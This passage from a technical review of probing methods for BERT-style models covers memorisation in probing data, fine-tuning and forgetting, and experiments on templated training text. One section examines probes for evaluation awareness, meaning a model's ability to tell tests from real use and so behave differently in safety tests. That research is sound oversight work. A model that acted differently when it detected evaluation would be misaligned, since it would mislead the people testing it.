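They compared two models on what remained. In the tuned model, training adjusted all of BERT. In the frozen model, BERT kept its original parameters, and training adjusted only the small answer layer on top.

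| | Frozen BERT | Tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Quoref, all questions (F1) | 10.2 | 69.5 |
| Quoref, after both filters (F1) | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Coreference probe (micro F1) | 81.7 ± 1.7 | 83.1 ± 0.7 |

The tuned model did much better on the filtered questions, but the probe scores were nearly the same. Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that the tuned BERT encoded coreference better and that the probe had missed the improvement. They reasoned that the answer layer has too few parameters to have learned coreference by itself.

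Another explanation fits these scores equally well. BERT may already have represented coreference after pre-training, and fine-tuning may have taught it to use this information to find answers. The frozen model had an F1 of only 10.2 on Quoref before any filtering, and freezing BERT also cut performance by 50% to 70% on the other question-answering datasets. The frozen model therefore did poorly on question answering in general, and an unchanged coreference score might be correct. The researchers needed evidence about the probing data to show that the probe had missed a change.

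### What the coreference data permits

The data came from OntoNotes, the corpus that van Aken and colleagues also used for entities and coreference. Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote a simple memorising program that had no access to BERT. If a test item had appeared in the training data, the program drew a label according to how often each label had occurred with that item. Otherwise it guessed from the overall label frequencies. It scored 78.1% on coreference, close to BERT's 81.2%. It scored 88.7% on parts of speech, against 96.1% for BERT, and 73.3% on entities, against 93.1%.

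In the coreference data, a classifier that always answers "no" is also right 78.33% of the time, because that share of the test pairs do not refer to the same thing. BERT scores only about 3 points higher. Even a large change in accuracy on the pairs that do corefer would barely change the average.

To find such changes, the researchers compared untuned BERT with the best and worst tuned versions on each kind of pair. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

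| Test pairs | Best tuned BERT | Worst tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.93 | −2.32 |
| Do not corefer | −1.22 | +1.10 |
| Do corefer | +13.27 | −14.68 |

The overall figure is an average in which the first kind of pair has 78.33% of the weight:

$$0.7833 \times (-1.22) + 0.2167 \times 13.27 \approx +1.9$$

The encoders trained on Quoref did better on this measure, as expected if Quoref teaches coreference. The worst encoder had a drop of 2.32 points, which matches the drop for the SQuAD model with random answers. If they are the same model, random answers damaged its coreference score far more than one would think from the fall from 81.2 to 78.9.

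This is good evidence that a flat average can hide a change, but weaker evidence about what changed. The best tuned model gained on pairs that corefer and lost slightly on those that don't, and the worst did the reverse. Part of the difference may be that the probes became more or less likely to answer "yes". But in every 100 test pairs, the best model gained about 3 correct answers for each one it lost, so such a shift is unlikely to explain everything. The researchers had first split the items by whether memorisation can solve them, and for coreference the larger changes appeared on the items it can solve. They did not retrain the probe on balanced data, which would have been a stronger correction.

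They ran no control task for coreference, arguing that with only two labels it would merely swap "yes" and "no". But Hewitt and Liang's method draws a label for each word independently, so a coreference version could draw a random "yes" or "no" for each pair of expressions instead of swapping all the labels.

Their models were not trained on bAbI, and their probes did not test for question types. Their findings therefore apply mainly to the grammar scores that stayed steady in the 2019 study, and only indirectly to the question-type score that fell.

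### How much a probe can memorise

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) extended the analysis to 17 probing datasets. They looked for test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. For example, if "Google" is always labelled "organisation" in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test from memory, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

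They removed these items and compared ordinary BERT with an untrained BERT, which has the same architecture but random parameters. The untrained network has learned no grammar, but it still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can use it to recognise words. The table gives a linear probe's accuracies on the datasets behind the three grammar probes of van Aken and colleagues. For coreference, the accuracies come from a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" pairs instead of the filtered set.

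| Probing data | Items open to memorisation | Trained BERT | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 70.5% | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Coreference | 36.6% | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Relations | 3.4% | 55.1 | 22.4 |

On the entity data, removing the memorisable items lowered the probe's accuracy by 5% of its original value with trained BERT and by 29% with untrained BERT, so the probe on untrained vectors evidently relied more on memorisation. But the published figures imply original scores of about 93% and 51%, so the trained model was already far ahead and the filtering widened its lead. On balanced coreference pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, the probe on untrained BERT scored 60.4%, so the words alone still help.

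Other researchers had proposed dealing with memorisation by changing the probe. A minimum description length probe measures how compactly one can describe the labels with the help of the vectors, and it counts the complexity of the classifier as part of the description. For a dataset $D$ with $n$ examples and a simple classifier with $p$ parameters, Ray Choudhury and Kalra use the approximation

$$L(D) \approx -\log P(D \mid \hat\theta) + \frac{p}{2}\log n$$

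where $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters that fit the data best. The second term is the same for trained and untrained BERT if both have the same probe and the same number of examples. The comparison then depends only on how well the probe fits, which an ordinary probe also measures. They conclude that such probes may not be necessary for large datasets, and that cleaning the data achieves much of what the new method was meant to do. Their argument relies on the approximation being accurate, and they did not test fine-tuned models.

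### Format and context in current models

Similar doubts apply to recent research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability may behave differently in safety tests than it does with real users. Researchers often look for the ability by training a probe to tell benchmark questions from real users' messages using the model's hidden states. But benchmark questions also differ in format, with lettered options or the layout of a school maths problem, so the probe may detect only the format.

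Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. There were four groups of prompts:

- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic.
- **Evaluation, casual format:** opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
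- **Deployment, casual format:** users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

The standard probe was trained on only the first and third groups. A second probe, which Devbunova calls paired, was trained on all four. Both were linear and used the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

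| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified messages by their format. It classified none of the original ShareGPT messages as evaluation, but 94.5% of the rewritten ones. Probes at the other layers gave similar results, classifying 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten messages as evaluation.

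Devbunova also ruled out several simpler explanations. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova sampled messages with nearly the same length distribution as the questions. Rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the standard probe. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers could not have caused the effect.

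This experiment is a stronger test than a control task would be. A probe that detects lettered options uses one shared cue and memorises nothing, so it might do badly on random labels and therefore have high selectivity. Devbunova's fourth group exposes the cue by pairing the benchmark format with the opposite label.

### Did the paired probe learn the source?

The paired probe made far fewer errors, and Devbunova concluded that it had learned the underlying context. But it could instead have learned to recognize ShareGPT material, since both deployment groups came from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group did. Such a probe would classify all four groups correctly without representing whether the model is under test.

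Rewriting a message as a multiple-choice question changes its layout but preserves its topic and much of its content. A probe could learn the topics ShareGPT users tend to ask about and recognise them in the new format. The rewritten messages might also share phrasing typical of DeepSeek-V3. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and open a dialogue, whereas a ShareGPT message typically asks an assistant for something. A linear probe on a vector with thousands of numbers can combine several such cues.

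The reported accuracies don't distinguish between these explanations, because the test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts. Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the pooled data and tested it on the remaining 20%. If an original message was in the training part and its rewritten version was in the test part, the probe could even have recognised the topic of that message.

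In a further test, Devbunova gave both probes 920 prompts from new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models comply with harmful requests. These prompts come from evaluation benchmarks, but the paired probe classified none of them as evaluation. One would expect this result from a probe that had learned to recognise its training sources. It would also be the correct result if the requests look like messages from malicious users, so the test supports the source explanation but doesn't establish it.

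A better test would exclude whole sources from training. The probe could learn from MMLU and GSM8K, then classify ARC questions and real users' messages from a collection other than ShareGPT. The experiment also needs benchmark questions rewritten as casual messages, to match the ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions. Each source would then appear in both formats.

Even this would leave a problem with the labels. A ShareGPT message reformatted as a four-option question counts as deployment only because its content came from ShareGPT. No user typed it in that form, and a model that took it for a test question would arguably be right. The 94.5% figure shows that the standard probe responds to format, but counting all of these classifications as errors assumes that a prompt's origin determines its context.

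### Probes built from matched prompts

Devbunova's criticism applies less directly to some of the earlier work it was meant to question. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built their preferred probe from pairs of nearly identical prompts. Both prompts in a pair asked whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" and "no" as the options, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Both had the same format, so the probe could not have learned to distinguish benchmark layouts from chat messages during training.

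A probe of this kind is the average difference between the hidden states of paired prompts:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right), \qquad s(x) = a(x) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the two prompts in pair $i$, $a$ is the hidden state and $s(x)$ is the score of a new prompt. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens in the new prompt. They reported results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

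Nguyen and colleagues' probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.816 on a dataset about stages of a model's development and use. A random direction reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. These controls rule out some crude cues, but counting special characters is a poor way to detect a multiple-choice layout. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers by its score on this same dataset, which probably inflates the 0.816 somewhat. They did not choose a layer this way for the random direction.

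A new prompt's format could still affect its score. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that some real users' maths questions resembled benchmark problems and got test-like scores. One of their other five probes was trained to distinguish theory-of-mind questions from ShareGPT conversations. That probe could have learned differences between the sources, so Devbunova's criticism applies to it directly.

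Two later studies used similar probes with different controls. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) followed the averaging method of Nguyen and colleagues. As a control, they also trained a logistic-regression probe on the original prompts of the same development-stage dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of prompts excluded from training. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher at every level of rewriting, so the probe didn't depend on exact wording. But the rewritten prompts kept their meaning and came from one dataset, so differences in subject matter between its evaluation and deployment prompts could survive the rewriting. They also used Devbunova's four groups, but only to test the models' answers, so their study doesn't show whether the paired probe learned context or source.

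In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from only 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, and a control with random directions did not separate the prompts in this way. But at several layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank evaluation and deployment prompts the wrong way round.

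Heidari and colleagues matched the format of their training pairs, but not of their test prompts. All the deployment prompts in the test came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and all the evaluation prompts came from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A direction learned from matched pairs might separate these datasets because it responds to formal or structured text. Beating a random direction doesn't rule this out, because a random direction would be unlikely to separate them this way. Matched training pairs prevent a probe from learning a format difference, but the test prompts must also be matched to show that its score doesn't depend on one.

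### Controls for the 2019 curves

The bAbI model's steady grammar scores are weaker evidence against forgetting than they appear. A probe could label about 70% of the entity test items from memory, and van Aken and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer, the kind that memorised most readily in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. BERT could therefore lose some of its ability to recognise entities from context while the probe still labelled familiar names correctly.

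Their coreference curve is less affected by the imbalance between "yes" and "no" pairs because they used macro F1. On the OntoNotes test set, always answering "no" gives 78% accuracy but a macro F1 of only about 44%, since the F1 for "yes" is zero. The relation task is the most informative of the three because only 3.4% of its test items are open to memorisation. The steady relation scores therefore suggest that fine-tuning on bAbI did not damage everything, though they cover only one kind of information.

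Shortcuts in the probing data often hide a loss, but one could also explain why the question-type score fell. If the probe relied on the questions' wording, the lower score could mean only that fine-tuning on bAbI made unfamiliar phrases harder to recognise. ELMo's second layer shows that this is possible in principle, because the probe's accuracy fell slightly there while its ability to recognise words fell ten times as much.

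Researchers could test this explanation with a control task that gives each opening phrase in the TREC questions, such as "What is" or "How many", a random label. They would train the same probe to predict the label from untuned BERT and from the bAbI model. If the control score fell about as much as the question-type score, the bAbI model might mainly have lost details of wording. If only the question-type score fell, that would be better evidence that the model had lost information about the types themselves.

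A crossed test in the style of Devbunova would separate type from wording more directly. The researchers could train the probe on "where" questions about places and "who" questions about people, then test it on questions such as "What city hosted the games?" and "What inventor built the first telephone?" A probe that had learned only the opening words would fail on these with any version of BERT. If the probe succeeded with untuned BERT but failed with the bAbI model, the loss of "where" and "who" could not explain the failure, because neither word appears in the test questions. The bAbI model might still contain the information in a form that the probe had not learned to use, so the researchers would also need to train a new probe on some of the "what" questions and see whether its score recovered.

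## Controlled training data: what probes find when the structure is varied

Van Aken and colleagues attributed the drop in question-type information to bAbI's fixed structure, but they were comparing models trained on very different datasets. A more direct test is to change one feature of the training data, train the same model again and see whether the probe scores change. Researchers have done this with sentence pairs, invented biographies and strings of numbers, though none of the experiments described here used bAbI stories. The results are relevant to three possible causes of the drop: the question type was redundant, the sentences were repetitive, or fine-tuning damages some information regardless of the data.

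### Properties that cannot help with the task

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used this task to test whether a model encodes a property that doesn't help it do the task. They extracted 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, choosing pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense can't help a model trained on these pairs, because it is the same in every sentence. They built similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

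They then froze each network and trained a probe to predict the property in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their four networks, which reads a sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. It started from either GloVe vectors, pretrained on large amounts of text, or random word vectors.

| Property | GloVe, ordinary pairs | GloVe, property constant | Random, ordinary pairs | Random, property constant |
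|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With GloVe vectors, the score was lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons when the property was constant, but the average drop over all 12 was only 0.8 points. Most of the information about tense evidently came from the pre-trained word vectors, and training that didn't require this information removed little of it.

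The experiment closely resembles fine-tuning a model only on bAbI's task 1. Every question in that task asks for a place, so question type is constant, as tense is in the past-tense pairs. In both cases the probe's own data contain all the values of the property. Like the networks with GloVe vectors, BERT can distinguish question types before training on the task. If bAbI worked like the past-tense pairs, fine-tuning would have left the question-type score roughly unchanged.

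The match has limits. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers such as BERT. They selected the sentences with automatic rules that agreed with the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. They also compared two trained networks, whereas van Aken and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with an untuned one. If training on any MultiNLI pairs erased some information about tense, both trained networks would have lost it, and comparing them would not show the loss.

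In a second experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a, b and c began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, so its presence was unrelated to the answer, and probes still detected it well above chance. The probes did less well on networks with smaller hidden states, although these networks did the main task about equally well. A network with a small hidden state may therefore discard information the task doesn't require. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, more than those of any network in this experiment, so their size isn't an obvious reason for BERT to discard the question type.

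These results undermine the inference that a model will lose information it doesn't need. Redundancy explains why a bAbI model could lose the question type without becoming less accurate, but not why it would. Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, since networks pick up so much that they never use. By the same reasoning, the drop in probing score on bAbI is more interesting than a steady score would have been.

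### Forgetting without templates

Fine-tuning itself might be that cause. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks that use natural text, namely MultiNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between the words of a sentence). They then ran the edge probes of Tenney and colleagues. The table shows some of the changes in micro F1, with an untrained BERT for scale.

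| Probe | Before fine-tuning | MultiNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −10.0 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |

Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so many of these changes could be due to chance. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting. The biased probing data discussed earlier may explain why some scores stayed steady, but the relation data allow little memorisation, and the SQuAD model's relation score still hardly changed.

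To find out where BERT had changed, they used representational similarity analysis, which needs no probe. They took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens, once with the untuned model's vectors $h$ and once with the tuned model's vectors $h'$. The score for a layer is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{\cos(h_i,h_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\cos(h'_i,h'_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

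A score of 1 means the tokens have kept the same pattern of similarities. On Wikipedia sentences, the SQuAD model stayed close to untuned BERT up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The MultiNLI model changed least, with a score of 0.84 even at the second-to-last layer, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5 onwards. Van Aken and colleagues' SQuAD model gained question-type information from layer 5 onwards, somewhat earlier than this analysis suggests. The two findings are compatible because a trained probe can detect a change too small to affect the overall pattern.

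Fine-tuning also changed the vectors of text from the training domain much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. If fine-tuning on bAbI has the same effect, the TREC questions in the question-type probe should have kept most of their original representation, because they are so unlike bAbI text. A clear drop in probe accuracy on them would then be hard to attribute to this kind of change. However, the parsing results show that the depth of the change depends on the task, and nobody has reported this analysis for a bAbI model.

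Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found larger losses. They trained linear probes on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One probe was trained to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It used the vector of the marker at the start of the input. The table gives the average change in this probe's accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on grammaticality judgements (CoLA) or on the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2).

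| Model | CoLA, layers 0–6 | CoLA, layers 7–12 | SST-2, layers 0–6 | SST-2, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.1 | +4.7 | −1.0 | −4.6 |
| RoBERTa | +0.6 | +5.4 | −2.4 | −7.2 |
| ALBERT | +1.6 | +3.4 | −1.9 | −5.2 |

The pattern resembles the contrast between SQuAD and bAbI. The score rose when the task was judging grammar, which requires word order, and fell when it was judging whether a review is positive, which rarely does. But film reviews are natural sentences, so a model can lose information that its task hardly needs even without templates in its training data.

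Probing the average of all the tokens' vectors reduced the gains to between 0.7 and 1.7 points in the upper layers, so fine-tuning on CoLA had mostly moved existing information into the first token. The SST-2 losses remained, at 2.7 to 4.9 points, so a move between tokens can't account for all of them. Mosbach and colleagues still couldn't tell whether the information was gone or had only become unreadable to a linear probe. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) report that fine-tuning adjusts BERT's vectors to the task while largely preserving their original arrangement, which favours a milder interpretation.

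Mosbach and colleagues also reconnected BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models. The models had become worse at predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. Replacing the top layers with the original ones showed that most of the damage was in those layers. In both studies, therefore, the main changes were near the output. This doesn't help explain the bAbI result, because a drop in the upper layers would fit both general forgetting and the selective loss of redundant information.

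Different methods probably explain why Merchant and colleagues found small losses and Mosbach and colleagues found larger ones. Merchant and colleagues followed the procedure of Tenney and colleagues, whose probes can combine all the layers, so a probe could recover from the lower layers what the upper ones had lost. Mosbach and colleagues used simpler probes and, like van Aken and colleagues, probed each layer separately.

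The results of Ravichander and colleagues also fit an account in which fine-tuning lowers some scores on almost any dataset and redundancy makes little further difference. SQuAD would be an exception for question type because training on its questions rewards the model for distinguishing types, and the resulting gain could outweigh the general loss. Mosbach and colleagues found that SQuAD training lowered the word-order score, so one dataset can add some kinds of information while reducing others. On this account, the bAbI model lost question-type information because its training did nothing to maintain it, and fixed sentence forms need not have contributed.

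### Rewording and reordering biographies

Unlike these studies, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) varied the wording of a fixed set of facts, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. In the basic dataset, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and only the first includes the person's name.

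Even this dataset is much less uniform than bAbI, because a program chose each sentence from about 50 templates, but each person's facts appear in only one form. Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person up to five biographies with new wording, a new sentence order or both.

They trained a GPT-2-style model on the biographies from scratch, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as where Anya was born, and tested it on questions about the other half. They also probed the model before this fine-tuning. As it read a biography, they took the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the facts, and trained a nearly linear probe to predict all six facts from each position. Their curves therefore show probing results by position in the text, whereas van Aken and colleagues' curves show them by layer.

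| Biographies per person | Employer decoded at the first position | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The changes are easiest to follow through the employer, which comes fifth in the fixed order:

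1. **One biography in a fixed order.** When the model has to predict "Meta", it has already read Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. It can learn to associate "Meta" with this whole combination, because nothing in training requires it to link "Meta" to the name alone. The probe finds almost nothing about the employer until the word just before it, where accuracy jumps to nearly 100%.
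2. **Several wordings in the same order.** The surrounding words now vary, so a link to any particular phrase is less reliable. The probe decodes the birth city, which comes second, 44.6% of the time at the first position, up from 5.9%. The employer still has four facts in front of it and remains hard to decode early.
3. **Several orders with the same wording.** In some of Anya's biographies, the employer now comes straight after her name. The name is then the only clue to who she is, so the model has to link the two directly.
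4. **Both changes together.** The probe decodes all six facts almost perfectly at the first position, and the model can answer questions that mention only a name.

Putting each person's sentences in a single random order hardly helps. The employer then comes first for about a sixth of the people, which accounts for most of the 21.4%. The training data needs to present each person's facts in several arrangements, not just vary the arrangement from person to person. This suggests that adding sentence templates to bAbI might change little if each kind of event still appeared in the same arrangement.

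The basic model had learned the facts, since it predicted the first token of each one with over 99% accuracy when it read the biographies. A probe at the name would have made the employer seem missing, although the model could produce it later in the text. Fine-tuning on bAbI could have moved question-type information similarly, for instance from the words of the question to the marker at the start of the input. Van Aken and colleagues' probe would have missed it there because it received only the question's tokens.

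Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether varying some of the training data affects what a model learns from the rest. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left the original people's biographies unchanged. After the model was fine-tuned on questions about the celebrities, its accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and probes showed that their facts were more directly linked to their names. A low score for one kind of text can therefore depend on what else was in the training data, which is another reason to find out whether a probed bAbI model was trained on one task or on all 20.

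Allen-Zhu and Li trained a similar model with BERT's method of predicting hidden words. Even with varied biographies, it could answer questions only when the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a month, day and year. It learned to predict a birth city from the state written next to it, and the state from the city, with little need for the person's name. The benefits of varied text in a GPT-style model may therefore not carry over to BERT, although bAbI's mostly one-word answers would avoid this problem.

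The main biography task also differs from bAbI because the model stores Anya's employer in its parameters during training, whereas a bAbI model reads John's location in the story and must forget it for the next one. The biographies therefore show that the arrangement of text affects where a probe can find information, but we can't use them to predict whether varied stories would preserve the question type.

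### More templates and more tasks

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) separated the number of templates from how the templates differed. They trained 4-layer transformers on sequences of 50 tokens, each containing one of 100 facts, which were pairs of tokens. The rest of each sequence came from one of 10 templates. Depending on the experiment, the templates differed in their background patterns, in the positions of the two fact tokens, or in both. The researchers trained the models on each fact in one to nine of the templates and tested it in the rest.

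The model eventually became perfect on combinations of facts and templates that it had seen, at every level of variety. Its results on new combinations depended on how the templates differed. When the background patterns varied but each fact appeared in only one or two templates, the model became worse at continuing the patterns around a fact in a new template. When the positions varied, it sometimes failed to put the fact in the right place. The model also took longer to learn the facts when there was more variety, and an intermediate amount worked best when training was limited.

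One of their interventions resembles a probe. They retrained only the output layer, which converts the last hidden state into a prediction, on highly varied data. This didn't repair a model trained on uniform data, so the last layer's hidden states lacked some of the needed information in a form the output layer could use. This is closer to a real loss of information than the biographies result, where information shifted from one position to another. But these models were trained from scratch, while BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia before it saw any bAbI story.

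The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained small models on between 1 and 16 mathematical tasks, then used linear probes to look for properties the models had not been trained to output. It scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that a probe can predict. For tasks about integers, $R^2$ at the transformer's last layer rose from 0.200 with one training task to 0.371 with 16.

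This suggests that a model trained on all 20 bAbI tasks might represent more properties than a model trained only on task 1, including some that no task directly rewards. The researchers warn against attributing the gain to any particular related task, because they varied how many tasks the model was trained on, not whether a specific task was included.

### Which of two rules a model learns

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied the problem of models skipping the reasoning, which is separate from losing the question type. They trained models on data with two possible rules. The intended feature always gives the correct label. The shortcut feature usually occurs with it, but sometimes occurs alone and gives the wrong label. They varied how often the shortcut occurred alone, from never to half of the training examples.

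Lovering and colleagues were motivated by a known failure of BERT. After training on MultiNLI, it tends to label "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. They suspected that BERT relies on word overlap because it is easier to extract than these roles.

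They measured ease of extraction with a minimum description length. A classifier learns a feature from successively larger amounts of data, and each new block of labels $y_{B_i}$ costs more bits the worse the classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts it:

$$\mathrm{MDL} = \sum_i -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_{B_i} \mid x_{B_i})$$

Here $x_{B_i}$ are the inputs in block $i$ and $\theta_{i-1}$ are the classifier's parameters after the earlier blocks. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low total. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model at this stage, so they measured how readily a model can learn a feature, which isn't quite what a probe on frozen hidden states measures.

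In the first experiment, a small network read sequences of 10 numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, both features were about equally easy to extract, and the network learned the intended rule perfectly once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, it was harder to extract, with a description about 1,000 times longer than the shortcut's. The network then kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

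They repeated the test with 20 sets of English sentences, in which a model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. In one set, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. The easier the intended feature was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer examples that contradicted the shortcut a model needed before it adopted the right rule. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. For some pairs of features, the models learned the right rule without any such examples.

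Because small grammars generated these sentences, they are closer in form to bAbI than MultiNLI or SQuAD is. They suggest asking how often a bAbI task's shortcut fails in training and how hard the shortcut is to extract compared with the intended reasoning. For example, if the pronoun shortcut in task 11 never fails in the training stories, only ease of extraction could lead BERT to work out who "he" is. The varied stories in Dyna-bAbI may have helped T5 partly by including more cases in which crude rules fail.

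Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a later study that found a similar association, in which the ease of extracting gender from language models predicted their gender bias on two tasks.

Training a model to avoid a shortcut may make the shortcut easier to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports this result for word overlap and negation words. Lovering and colleagues measured features before the final training and used the scores to predict what a model would learn, so the two findings are compatible. The bAbI model's question-type score was measured after training, so it is a poor guide to the rule the model came to rely on.

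### An experiment on bAbI itself

Together, these studies make redundancy alone a weak explanation for the 2019 result. They differ more on how much fine-tuning removes, and none of them separates a constant question type from repetitive sentences, which go together in most bAbI tasks. An experiment could vary the two independently by fine-tuning the same BERT on four versions of bAbI with equal numbers of questions, repeating each run several times, and comparing the question-type scores with those of the untuned model. In the versions with several question types, "where" and "who" questions would be about the same stories, so the answer would depend partly on the question type. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the score if it is the only cause.

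| Training stories | Redundant type causes the loss | Fixed sentence forms cause the loss | Fine-tuning causes the loss on any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, one question type | falls | falls | falls |
| Templates, several question types | no fall | falls | falls |
| Varied sentences, one question type | falls | no fall | falls |
| Varied sentences, several question types | no fall | no fall | falls |

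The causes could also combine. For example, if the score fell only in the first version, neither redundancy nor fixed sentences would be enough on its own to lower it. If the score rose in the two versions with several question types, that would fit the idea that useful information can outweigh a general loss, as may have happened with SQuAD.

Most of the materials already exist. Tamari and colleagues' generator can produce several kinds of question about one story, and a language model could rewrite the stories in more natural sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li used Llama this way to produce a second set of biographies, and discarded any version that left out one of the six facts. Rewritten bAbI stories would need a stricter check, because changing the order of two events can change the answer.

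## Interventions: whether models use what probes decode from templated stories

A probe can decode a property that a model never uses. For example, the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained encoded tense even when it could not help with the task. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers intervene by changing its hidden states as it runs and checking whether its answer changes. Suppose a model has read that John has the football and is in the playground. A researcher could replace the vectors that encode John's location with vectors from a story in which he is in the kitchen. If the answer to "Where is the football?" changes from "playground" to "kitchen", the model was using John's location to locate the football. Researchers can also erase the information and check whether the later layers can still produce the right answer.

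### Erasing what a probe can read

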